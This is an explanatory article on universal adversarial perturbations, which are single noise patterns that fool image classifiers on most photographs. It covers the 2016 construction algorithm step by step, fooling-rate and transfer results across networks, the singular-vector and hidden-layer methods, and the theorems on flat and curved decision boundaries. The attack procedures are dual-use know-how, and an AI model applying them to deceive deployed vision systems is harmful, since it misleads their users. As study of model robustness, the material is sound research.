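# What universal adversarial perturbations reveal about shared features inside models

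## Universal perturbations and the question they raise

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single fixed change that makes a machine-learning model err on most of the inputs it is added to. The best-known examples affect image classifiers, programs that assign photographs labels such as "bicycle" or "hen". In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found single patterns of faint noise that changed the labels of most photographs in a large test set. Researchers have since found similar perturbations for models that process text, either alone or together with images.

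Researchers already knew that a tiny change computed for one photograph could fool a neural network, and a peculiarity of that photograph might explain it. A pattern that works on thousands of unrelated photographs needs a different explanation. Pictures of a bicycle and a hen have little in common, so their vulnerability to the same pattern presumably comes from how the model processes them. This raises the questions of what the two pictures share inside the model and whether other models have it too.

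### The basic terms

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, computes a score for every possible label, and returns the label with the highest score. Mathematicians treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, so an image of 10,000 pixels is a point in 10,000 dimensions. A direction in that space specifies how to change all the numbers at once in fixed proportions, for example by raising one pixel a little and lowering another by twice as much. Combining a few directions in every possible amount gives a low-dimensional subspace, much as all the combinations of "north" and "east" give a plane inside three-dimensional space.

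An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model give a wrong output. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "adversarial example" for the altered input itself. Researchers measure the size of the change with a norm, which gives the size of a list of numbers. The max norm is the largest absolute value in the list, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squares. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited the max norm of their perturbations to 10 in one set of experiments and the Euclidean norm to 2,000 in another. A typical image has a max norm of about 250 and a Euclidean norm of about 50,000, so each limit is about 4% of the typical image's norm.

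The decision boundary between two labels is the set of inputs for which the classifier scores both labels equally. The smallest perturbation that changes an input's label takes the shortest path to the boundary, so it meets the boundary at a right angle. Its length is the input's distance from the boundary, and its direction, called the normal, shows which way the boundary faces at that point.

The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when someone adds the perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call a perturbation $v$ universal if its norm stays below a chosen limit and its fooling rate on inputs drawn from the data reaches a chosen level. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, a survey by Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), instead defines the fooling rate as the share of perturbed images that the model gets wrong. If a classifier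 already errs on 25 of 100 clean images, a perturbation of zero has a fooling rate of 0% under the older definition and 25% under the survey's, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.

A universal perturbation fools one model on many images. A perturbation transfers across models when it also fools a model it wasn't computed for. *BackWeak* (2025) lists universality and transfer as separate properties, while *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) combines them, describing universal perturbations as misleading "multiple inputs and models". A perturbation can transfer without being universal. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) computed input-specific perturbations, one for each handwritten digit, against a neural network, and then showed the altered digits to a much simpler linear classifier.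 When both models erred, the linear classifier picked the same wrong numeral 84.6% of the time.

### Small changes that add up

Arithmetic alone can produce a universal perturbation. For example, suppose a classifier takes 10,000 input numbers, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the products. It returns label A if the total is positive and label B if it is negative.

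If we change each of an input's 10,000 values by 0.02, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, each change adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the score, and together they add 2. This increase doesn't depend on the original values, so every input's score rises by exactly 2.

If the changes keep their size but take random signs, each contributes 0.0002 or −0.0002 with equal chance, and most of the contributions cancel. The average effect is zero, and the typical effect is 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth of the effect with matched signs. The two perturbations have the same norm, whichever norm one uses, and differ only in direction.

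Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, in general, if a model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. The effect grows in proportion to $n$, while the max norm of the perturbation stays at $\epsilon$. If the signs were random, the effect would grow only with the square root of $n$. The problem therefore gets worse in high dimensions, which is surprising to people whose intuitions come from three.

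Whether a shift of 2 changes a label depends on how far the scores are from zero. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the change to each input number that reverses a score's sign without changing its size. This change is twice the absolute value of the score, divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Here that sum is 100, so a change of 0.02 in each number moves a score of 1 to −1.

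Suppose that all the A inputs score between 0 and 1.5 and all the B inputs between −1.5 and 0. Adding the perturbation raises every B score above zero, which flips the label. It also raises every A score, to between 2 and 3.5, so the A inputs keep their label. If the two classes are equally common, the fooling rate is 50%, and a stronger perturbation cannot increase it. Subtracting the same perturbation flips every A and no B. A single vector can therefore flip only one of the two classes, but a single direction can flip both if the sign is chosen for each input. For this reason, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) separately defines a universal direction as one for which either adding or subtracting the vector changes the label of most inputs.

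Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell images of 3s from images of 7s, and it erred on 1.6% of test images. They then shifted every pixel by a quarter of its range, following the signs of the weights for one digit and the opposite signs for the other, and the error rate rose to 99%. Adding the same vector to every image, without reversing it between digits, could have made the classifier misread the 3s or the 7s, but not both.

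The 50% ceiling disappears with more labels. If 1,000 labels are equally common, a perturbation that pushes every input to the same label changes the label of 99.9% of inputs.

Deep networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how much of the linear example applies to them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same accumulation of small changes to explain their errors. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly and found that networks are markedly less linear along adversarial directions than along random ones. The example shows that small changes can add up to a large effect on every input, but it does not establish that deep networks fail for that reason.

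### Four claims that are easy to run together

In the linear example one list of weights does everything. It sets the direction to which every input is sensitive, it is the rule by which the classifier tells A from B, and nothing else affects the output. Carry that picture over to a deep network and four different claims start to look like one:

1. Different inputs share directions to which the model's output is sensitive.
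2. The model uses those directions for its task.
3. Different models share those directions.
4. A few of those directions govern a given behaviour.

A universal perturbation is direct evidence only that inputs share a sensitive direction. Extending the example shows that the task need not use this direction and that other models need not share it. Suppose the classifier has a second block of 10,000 inputs that are zero in every training example, with weights that also start at random values of 0.01 or −0.01. The usual training methods adjust a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so these weights never change. Changing each input in the block by 0.02, with the same sign as its weight, adds 2 to every score. This perturbation is as universal as the original, even though the block never helped the classifier tell A from B. A second classifier trained on the same data from a different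 random start will have different signs in that block, so the same perturbation will typically move its scores by only about 0.02.

Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data, so a perturbation aligned with one network's weights is roughly aligned with another's. The 84.6% agreement supports this hypothesis, though they conceded that it does not explain every mistake that carries over between models.

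The number of perturbations that work is a poor guide to the number of directions a model relies on. In the original example with 10,000 inputs, changing only the first 5,000 by 0.04 each, following the signs of the weights, raises the score by 2. Doing the same to the last 5,000 also raises it by 2. These two perturbations have no pixel in common, so they are at right angles to each other, yet both work on a classifier whose output depends on one direction.

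### Why disruption does not reveal a single cause

A behaviour that depends on many parts can fail when any one of them is disrupted, so destroying a behaviour by pushing along a direction does not show that the behaviour resides in that direction. Neuroscientists know this problem from studies of brain damage. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated it in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a simulation of the chip from an early video-game console. They disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Disabling certain others stopped just one game. Each of these performed an elementary operation, such as part of an addition, that the game happened to need, so it would be wrong to call them "Donkey Kong transistors".

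Redundant causes create the opposite problem. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a philosophical example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so an investigator who removes one rock at a time concludes that neither mattered. Components of a neural network can back each other up in the same way. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous causes of this kind in large language models, although researchers had found backup components that take over when the main one is removed. A perturbation spread across thousands of input values may well disable a mechanism and its backup together, which the experimenter would see as one intervention with one effect.

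Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and overwrote their values with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer ("France") to the correct one. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the preference. A researcher who found only one of these subsets could easily have reported it as the place where the model computes the answer.

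In another experiment by Yavuz, setting 12 neurons to zero in a model that was answering questions about capital cities cut its preference for the right answer by 27%, and the effect carried over to new questions. Replacing the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that every answer depended on, and there was no sign that they held information about any particular city. A universal perturbation might likewise work on every input because it disrupts something the model relies on for all of them.

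Theory suggests that such multiplicity is normal. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) listed every candidate explanation of some very small networks and found several circuits (sub-networks that carry out a task) that each reproduced the full network's behaviour without error. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that language models have several faithful circuits for the same task, with little overlap between them, and attributes this to superposition, the packing of more features into a model than it has dimensions.

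### Counting directions with singular values

To show that a few directions govern something, we have to count directions without counting repeats and near-repeats separately. The standard tool is singular values. The method finds the direction along which a collection of vectors extends most, then the direction at right angles to it along which the collection extends most, and so on. Each singular value measures how far the collection extends along one of these directions. The number of singular values above zero is the number of dimensions the collection spans.

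If 100 vectors of length one all lie on the same line, the matrix they form has one non-zero singular value, 10. If they are all at right angles to one another, it has 100 singular values of 1. The squares add up to 100 either way. Real collections fall in between. Austin (2009), in *We Recommend a Singular Value Decomposition*, works through a black-and-white picture of 15 by 25 pixels that has only three kinds of column. It has three non-zero singular values, 14.72, 5.22 and 3.31, so storing it takes 123 numbers instead of 375. After a scanner adds some noise, the values are 14.15, 4.67, 3.00, 0.21, 0.19 and so on down to 0.05. None is zero any more, but there is still a clear drop after the third.

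Universal perturbations can be analyzed through a set of normals, one for each image, that point the shortest way to the decision boundary. In a linear classifier with two labels, the normals all lie on one line, so the matrix they form has one non-zero singular value. With ten labels, they span at most nine dimensions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved in their 2017 analysis that if the boundary is flat near the images and the normals fit into $m$ dimensions, some universal direction works at a length that grows as √$m$, whereas random noise in a space of $d$ dimensions needs a length that grows as √$d$. For ten labels and 10,000 input dimensions, these factors are 3 and 100.

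Singular values often shrink gradually, without the drop seen in the scanned picture, so the number of directions depends on the cutoff the analyst chooses. They also don't measure how much a model uses a direction. In the classifier with the extra block of untrained inputs, every normal lies on one line, so there is only one non-zero singular value, but half of the weights that define that line were never used to classify anything.

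## One perturbation that fooled image classifiers on most photographs

In the linear example, a single direction moves every input's score. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for something similar in six real image classifiers. All six were convolutional networks, which slide small pattern-detecting filters across a picture. They sorted photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. CaffeNet and VGG-F were the shallowest, and ResNet-152, with 152 layers, was the deepest. Better classifiers have long since replaced them, but researchers still use the same set-up to compare methods.

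### How the algorithm builds a perturbation

In symbols, the two conditions for a perturbation $v$ to be universal are:

1. $\|v\|_p \le \xi$
2. $P\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$

Here $\xi$ is the largest value allowed for the perturbation's norm, with $p=2$ for the Euclidean norm and $p=\infty$ for the max norm. The label the network gives to image $x$ is $\hat{k}(x)$. The minimum fooling rate is $1-\delta$, so $\delta = 0.2$ means at least 80% of labels must change.

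The algorithm builds $v$ from a sample of images:

1. Start with $v = 0$.
2. Add the current $v$ to the next image. If its label changes, move on to the following image.
3. If the label stays the same, find the smallest extra change that pushes the perturbed image across a decision boundary, and add that change to $v$.
4. If $v$ is now too large, replace it with the nearest vector within the limit. For a max norm of 10, this means cutting every value above 10 to 10 and raising every value below −10 to −10.
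5. After going through the whole sample, measure the fooling rate on it. Stop if the rate exceeds the target, and otherwise go through the sample again.

The algorithm is not guaranteed to work. Step 3 deals with one image at a time, so a correction for one image can undo the correction for another. In the linear example with two labels, it could run forever without getting past the 50% ceiling.

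The algorithm searches for any universal perturbation within the size limit, not the smallest one. Its result depends on the order of the images, so shuffling the sample gives a different perturbation.

### Fooling rates

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the algorithm on 10,000 training images, ten from each category, and tested the resulting perturbations on 50,000 other images. When no pixel value could change by more than 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, the fooling rate ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. When the perturbation's Euclidean norm was instead limited to 2,000, the rate ranged from 82.0% for GoogLeNet to 90.3% for VGG-16. Fooling rates on the training images exceeded those on the new images by at most 2.4 percentage points, so the perturbations did not depend on peculiarities of the sample.

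Even with a much smaller sample of 500 images, which included no examples from at least half of the categories, the algorithm found a perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the test images.

Later researchers got lower fooling rates with this algorithm but found stronger perturbations by other means. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists rates for the 2016 method of only 55.0% on GoogLeNet and 57.4% on ResNet-152, compared with 78.9% and 84.0% in the original paper. With 500 images, the rate on GoogLeNet was 15.9%.

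Their own method deliberately makes the search harder. At each step, it slightly adjusts the network's weights, and then the images, to make the network more confident in its original labels. It then searches for a perturbation that still fools the network. With 500 images, this method fooled GoogLeNet 88.1% of the time. With 10,000 images, it fooled five networks 95.9% of the time on average, compared with 82.5% in the figures originally published for the 2016 method. The networks were therefore even more vulnerable than the first experiments suggested.

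### The same perturbation on other networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested each perturbation on the five networks it wasn't computed for. The table gives the fooling rates in percent under the per-pixel limit. Each row is a perturbation, and each column is a network it was tested on.

| Computed for | CaffeNet | VGG-F | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
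| CaffeNet | 93.3 | 74.0 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 47.7 | 48.0 |
| VGG-F | 71.8 | 93.7 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| VGG-16 | 55.8 | 63.4 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 56.5 | 63.4 |
| VGG-19 | 57.2 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 43.8 | 46.2 | 39.2 | 39.8 | 78.9 | 45.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 50.5 | 84.0 |

Every perturbation changed at least 39% of the labels on every network. Perturbations transferred best between networks of similar design, changing 72–74% of labels between VGG-F and CaffeNet and 73–74% between VGG-16 and VGG-19.

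Transfer between VGG-19 and GoogLeNet was not symmetric. The perturbation for VGG-19 fooled GoogLeNet on 53.6% of images, but the one for GoogLeNet fooled VGG-19 on only 39.8%. The angle between the two networks' sensitive directions is the same both ways, so it can't explain this difference. The strength of the perturbation and how easily the other network is fooled presumably matter too.

All six networks used convolutional filters and learned from the same photographs, so either could explain the shared weakness. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations for vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and learn how the patches relate. One of these perturbations changed between 38% and 62% of the labels on five convolutional networks. The filters are therefore a less likely explanation, since a perturbation can transfer between networks that don't both use them. The experiment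 doesn't rule out the training photographs, because both kinds of network used ImageNet's categories.

### Most images received one of a few labels

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues examined which wrong labels the images received, which a fooling rate doesn't show. They drew a graph for GoogLeNet, with an arrow from one label to another if the perturbation made the network classify most images of the first category as the second. The graph had separate clusters, and within each cluster most arrows led to the same label, which they called dominant.

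The published version of the paper shows two of the clusters. One is mostly household objects, such as microwaves, refrigerators, wardrobes and window shades. The other mixes leopards and platypuses with digital clocks and space shuttles, and is hard to explain by what its members look like to a person.

The perturbation favours a few labels rather than scattering images at random among the 999 wrong ones, although the algorithm was not designed to aim for particular labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that these dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of images, which would make them easy to reach from many starting points, but they did not measure the regions. Favouring a few labels can produce a high fooling rate, much as a single perturbation can push every input of a linear classifier toward one label.

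### A test for a shared subspace

If the decision boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations, the best universal perturbation would need to be about as large as random noise with the same effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that fooling a classifier on most images would then take a Euclidean norm of about 20,000, ten times the limit they set. At a norm of 2,000, random noise fooled CaffeNet on only 10% of images, while the optimized perturbation fooled it on 85%. At comparable norms, the optimized perturbation also fooled it far more often than a perturbation computed for a single image, the sum of many such perturbations, or the average ImageNet picture.

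They therefore looked for a pattern in the directions of the decision boundaries. For each test image, they computed the normal to the nearest boundary and scaled it to length one, then calculated the singular values of the matrix of these normals. The values fell quickly, whereas those of a matrix of random vectors fell slowly, so many normals had much of their length in a small number of shared directions.

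To test whether these directions mattered, the researchers drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the first 100. They added it to images they hadn't used to find the subspace, and it changed the labels of nearly 38% of them, even though it hadn't been optimized to fool the classifier. Random noise from the full space of roughly 150,000 dimensions changed only 10%.

### What the gap between 38% and 85% leaves unexplained

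Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the algorithm, which finds a particularly effective direction in the subspace instead of a random one. But they don't report how much of the optimized perturbation lies in the subspace. It could be a well-chosen combination of the 100 directions, or owe much of its effect to directions outside the subspace. Testing the parts inside and outside the subspace separately would help settle this.

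A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that the random vector is long enough but often points the wrong way. The estimate of 20,000 is the typical distance from an image to the boundary multiplied by the square root of the number of dimensions. That square root is about 390, so the typical distance is about 50. A random vector of length 2,000 in a 100-dimensional subspace typically extends 2,000/√100 = 200 along any given direction in it. That is four times as far as necessary, but half of the time the vector points away from the boundary.

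If an image's normal lies entirely in the subspace and the boundary is flat, the chance that the vector extends at least 50 in the right direction is about 40%. This is close to the measured 38%, but the agreement is partly luck, because real normals lie only partly in the subspace and images have more than one boundary nearby. In this simplified picture, the random vector pushes half of the images the wrong way, which accounts for most of its failures, so making it longer would never raise the rate above 50%.

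The optimized perturbation must therefore push most images across a decision boundary, and a shared subspace doesn't guarantee that such a perturbation exists. If the normals pointed equally often in opposite directions, every vector in the subspace would push half of the images away from their nearest boundaries, so the subspace alone can't explain a rate of 85%. Perhaps the normals point one way more often than the other, or perhaps the perturbation carries images across boundaries other than the nearest, such as those of the dominant labels. The curvature of the boundary, which the same group studied later, may also contribute.

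Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a result that helps to locate the problem. It concerns classifiers with two labels and uses the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest. If the gradient changes slowly enough from place to place, the fooling rate of a subspace is at least roughly

$$P\big(m(x) \le \bar{\alpha}\epsilon\big) - \delta - \gamma.$$

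Here $m(x)$ is the score divided by the length of the gradient, which approximates the distance to the boundary, and $\epsilon$ is the largest perturbation allowed. The factor $\bar{\alpha}$ depends on how much of each gradient lies in the subspace. The share of inputs whose gradients lie mostly outside the subspace is at most $\delta$ (not the $\delta$ in the algorithm), and the share with weak gradients is at most $\gamma$. The bound is high when most inputs are close to the boundary and their gradients lie largely in the subspace.

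However, under this fooling rate, an attacker can choose a different vector from the subspace for each input, and can choose either sign even when the subspace is a single line. The theorem therefore explains why a small subspace can contain a successful perturbation for each photograph, but not why a single vector would work on 85% of them.

The leading direction alone doesn't seem to explain it either. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, computed input-specific perturbations for 64 images and used only their first singular direction as a universal perturbation. At 4% of the average image norm, it fooled VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet50 on 9–13% of images. They measured norms after standardizing the pixel values, which probably makes their 4% about half as large a change as the 4% in the original experiments. But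 even at 7%, the rate was only 14–21%. Using 128 or 1,024 images did no better.

### Five perturbations with little overlap

The algorithm's result depends on the order of the images, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five perturbations for GoogLeNet from shuffled versions of the same sample. They compared each pair by normalized inner product, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. No pair exceeded 0.1, which they took as a sign that the perturbations were diverse.

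They didn't compare this figure with what chance would produce, which is easy to calculate. In $n$ dimensions, the squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so each square is $1/n$ on average and a typical coordinate is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. The inner product with another unit vector is the coordinate along that vector. For two random unit vectors, it is therefore typically about 0.1 in 100 dimensions, but only about 0.0026 in the 150,000 dimensions of the full pixel space.

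An inner product of 0.1 is thus what we would expect from two random vectors in a subspace of about 100 dimensions. It is nearly 40 times what we would expect from two unrelated pixel patterns, but far below the 1 that would result if the algorithm kept finding the same vector. This is evidence that the perturbations lie in a shared subspace rather than along a single direction.

It is weak evidence about the number of dimensions, though. The inner products for the ten pairs were at most 0.1, while the largest of ten random inner products in 100 dimensions would typically be about 0.18. A maximum of 0.1 fits a few hundred dimensions better, and the number could be higher still if the actual maximum was well below 0.1.

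The perturbations could also share just one direction. Suppose 10% of each perturbation's squared length lies along that direction and the rest is unrelated noise. Every pair would again have an inner product of about 0.1. The variety of successful perturbations can't rule this out, because in the linear example two perturbations at right angles both worked by moving the same score. The singular values of the normals are better evidence that more than one direction is involved, because they describe the boundary itself.

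### Perturbations from a hidden layer

The 2016 algorithm searches for places where the label changes. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) ignored labels and instead tried to disturb a hidden layer, one of the network's processing steps between the input image and the final scores. If a small perturbation greatly changes the output of an early layer, it may cause errors in later layers.

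The Jacobian describes how a layer responds to small changes. It is a table with a row for each output of the layer and a column for each input value, and each entry gives the rate at which that output changes when that input value changes. For example, if an entry is 3, raising the input value by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.3. If $f_i(x)$ is the output of layer $i$ for image $x$ and $J_i(x)$ is the Jacobian, then for a small perturbation $\varepsilon$

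$$f_i(x+\varepsilon) - f_i(x) \approx J_i(x)\,\varepsilon.$$

The Jacobian differs from image to image because the layer isn't linear. To find a perturbation that works on many images, Khrulkov and Oseledets stacked the Jacobians of a batch of images into one matrix and looked for the $\varepsilon$ of a given max norm that produces the largest total change in the layer across the batch. This $\varepsilon$ is a generalized singular vector, with one norm for the input and another for the output.

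They estimated that the matrix for one layer of VGG-19 and 64 images would take up about 30 terabytes, so they used the power method, which only needs the matrix's products with vectors. Software can compute these without storing the matrix. The method starts with a vector, multiplies it by the matrix and then by the matrix with its rows and columns swapped, rescales the result and repeats. Each round strengthens the directions the layer responds to most.

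The best perturbations computed from 64 images, with the same per-pixel limit of 10, fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the 50,000 test images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet50 on 44%. On VGG-19, 16 images were enough to reach 56%. The 2016 algorithm reached only about 20% with 128 images and, by the later paper's estimate, would need about 3,000 to reach 60%.

So few images sufficed partly because the method extracts more information from each one. The 2016 algorithm finds at most one boundary crossing per image on each pass through the sample. A Jacobian has a row for every output of the layer, and the first pooling layer of VGG-19 has 802,816 outputs. An early layer also applies the same filters at every position in every photograph, so the most sensitive directions probably vary little between images.

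Kamath and colleagues proved a more general reason for their own method, which takes the first singular direction of a set of input-specific perturbations scaled to length one. The number of images needed to estimate this direction to a given accuracy grows in proportion to

$$r \log d,$$

where $d$ is the number of input values and $r$ is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. If all the perturbations lie on one line, $r$ is 1, and if 100 of them are at right angles to one another, $r$ is 100. What matters is therefore mainly how many directions the images share, and the number of pixels has little effect. The proof requires a clear gap between the first and second singular values, and it does not cover the Jacobian method. Khrulkov and Oseledets only hypothesized that a small batch would represent the whole dataset, but the result with 16 images supports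 them.

The layer that a perturbation disturbs most is not always the best one to attack. One layer of VGG-19 had a singular value of 3,064 and a fooling rate of 52%, while an earlier layer had a singular value of 785 and a fooling rate of 60%. Attacking layers near the input generally fooled the network more often. A large change inside the network evidently doesn't have to affect the label much, so sensitivity at a hidden layer is only a rough guide to which directions influence the output.

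These perturbations also transferred between networks. The one computed for VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet50 on 47%, more than those networks' own perturbations did. It consisted of clear, edge-like patterns. Khrulkov and Oseledets noticed that it resembled published pictures of what most strongly activates edge detectors in the early layers of GoogLeNet. They suggested that networks of all designs learn to detect edges, so adding false edges confuses them all. If so, the shared direction is a feature that the networks use. But the evidence is a visual resemblance, and they did not test whether removing the edge detectors would remove the vulnerability.

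Newer networks vary widely in how often they are fooled. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, applied the singular-vector method to nine networks with 256 images and the same per-pixel limit. It fooled ResNet101 on 50% of images, a vision transformer on 26% and EfficientNetB3 on 13%.

They also developed a version that alters only 5% of the pixels but can change those by their full range, so these perturbations are not small in the usual sense. This version had a fooling rate of 52.5% on the vision transformer, where the altered pixels formed a rough grid along the seams between the patches into which the network cuts every image. The seams are in the same place in every photograph, so inputs can share a weakness that comes from the network's design rather than from edges, fur or any other feature of the objects.

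## Why the directions that fool a classifier are also the ones it uses

In the 2016 experiments, a random vector from the subspace shared by the boundary normals fooled CaffeNet on 38% of photographs, while the optimized perturbation fooled it on 85%. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to explain the gap with one theorem for flat decision boundaries and another for curved ones.

Both theorems concern only whether images share sensitive directions. Those directions might be useless for classification, as the block of untrained inputs is in the linear example. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, tested this by deleting directions from images and measuring how well networks classified what was left.

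### A guarantee for flat boundaries

Let $r(x)$ be the smallest perturbation that changes the label of image $x$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues assume for simplicity that $r(x)$ has length 1 for every image, so the lengths in both theorems are multiples of the distance to the boundary.

The flat theorem assumes that some subspace of $m$ dimensions contains most of every normal, in the sense that the part of $r(x)$ inside the subspace has length at least $1-\xi$. It also assumes that the boundary near each image behaves like a flat wall, so that a perturbation changes the label if it extends at least 1 in the direction of $r(x)$. Then there is a vector $v$, no longer than

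$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{em}}{\delta(1-\xi)},$$

for which either adding or subtracting $v$ changes the label of at least a share $1-\delta$ of the images. Here $e$ is the constant 2.718…, $\delta$ is the share of images that may keep their label, and $\xi$ is the slack in how well the subspace fits the normals. (In the definition of a universal perturbation, $\xi$ was the limit on the perturbation's size. The two have nothing to do with each other.)

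The proof considers random vectors in the subspace. Once $\rho$ is several times $\sqrt{m}$, such a vector is large enough to fool the classifier on most images. If random vectors fool it on a share $1-\delta$ of images on average, at least one vector must fool it on at least that share.

For $m=100$, $\delta=0.2$ and $\xi=0.1$, the bound is 16.5/0.18, or about 92 times the distance to the boundary. Random noise in the 154,587 dimensions of a 227-by-227 colour image has to be about 390 times that distance.

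This comparison understates the advantage of the subspace, because 390 is only the length at which noise typically extends 1 along a normal, while the formula requires success on 80% of images. For the whole pixel space, with $m=154{,}587$ and no slack, the same formula gives about 3,240, which is 35 times the 92 for the subspace. The formula is also cautious, since a length of about 44 in the subspace is enough for 80% of images if we treat the random components as normally distributed.

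For ImageNet classifiers, 44 times the typical distance of 50 estimated earlier is a Euclidean norm of about 2,200. That is close to the 2,000 used in the experiments, so the flat theorem gets the size roughly right. But it only guarantees that $v$ or $-v$ fools the classifier on each image, so it can't explain how a single vector fooled CaffeNet on 85% of images.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also considered the flat theorem insufficient because the normals of deep networks, unlike those of a linear classifier, typically need more dimensions than there are labels. For a network with 1,000 labels, even $m=1{,}000$ dimensions raises the bound from 92 to about 290.

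### What curvature adds

Someone who walks parallel to a flat wall never reaches it. In a round room with a radius of 50 metres, someone who starts 1 metre from the wall and walks in a straight line parallel to the nearest part of it will hit the wall after √(50² − 49²), or about 10 metres, whether they go left or right.

A decision boundary that bends around an image is positively curved. If many images share a direction along which their boundaries curve positively, moving either way along it takes all of those images across their boundaries. A single vector can therefore fool the classifier on images whose boundary normals point in opposite directions.

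The theorem for curved boundaries assumes a subspace of $m$ dimensions in which the boundary curves by at least $\kappa$ along most directions. For almost every image, at most a share $\beta$ of the directions may be exceptions. Then some single vector, no longer than

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}},$$

changes the label of at least a share $1-\delta-\beta$ of the images. For $\kappa=0.01$, $m=100$ and $\delta=0.2$, the bound is 21.5 + 10, or about 31 times the distance to the boundary.

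The first term is needed because a random vector may point slightly away from the nearest part of the boundary, and then has further to go. This term shrinks as $m$ grows, because a random vector in a larger subspace is closer to being at right angles to any given normal. The second term is the distance to the curved boundary when moving at right angles to the normal. In the flat theorem the bound grows with $m$, because a vector can cross a flat boundary only through its component along the normal, and that component gets smaller. The curved theorem doesn't require the normals to lie in the subspace where the boundary curves.

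To find such a subspace, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how a function's slope changes. They analysed LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten categories. For each of 100 training images, they found the nearest point on the boundary, where two class scores tie, and computed the Hessian of the difference between those scores, keeping only the part along the boundary. They averaged the 100 tables and extracted the directions with the largest positive curvature.

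On 1,000 other images, the boundary also curved positively on average along random directions in this subspace, as long as the subspace had few enough dimensions. Random vectors from it fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of new images, and were a fifth as long as random noise must be to fool most of them. This matched the 2016 algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 training images, while this method needed 100. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did worse.

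This is good evidence for the curvature account because the researchers chose the subspace without searching for vectors that fool the network. They also drew slices through the boundaries of LeNet and CaffeNet, and found strong positive curvature in the direction of perturbations from the 2016 algorithm but almost none in random directions. The slices are weaker evidence, since a slice along any vector that takes an image across a boundary has to show a boundary nearby.

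Different networks partly shared the curved subspace. The closest directions in the subspaces for LeNet and another convolutional network, Network in Network, were nearly parallel, much closer to parallel than those in two random subspaces. On ImageNet, VGG-16's decision boundary mostly curved positively along a direction computed from CaffeNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use this overlap to explain why universal perturbations transfer between networks.

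### How well either approximation holds

Many networks use rectified linear units, which replace negative numbers with zero and make the network's output piecewise linear. The decision boundaries of these networks consist of flat facets, so their exact curvature is either zero or undefined. Jetley and colleagues point out that the measured curvature comes from comparing slopes at nearby points, which in effect smooths the facets into a curved surface, much as a polygon with many sides approximates a circle.

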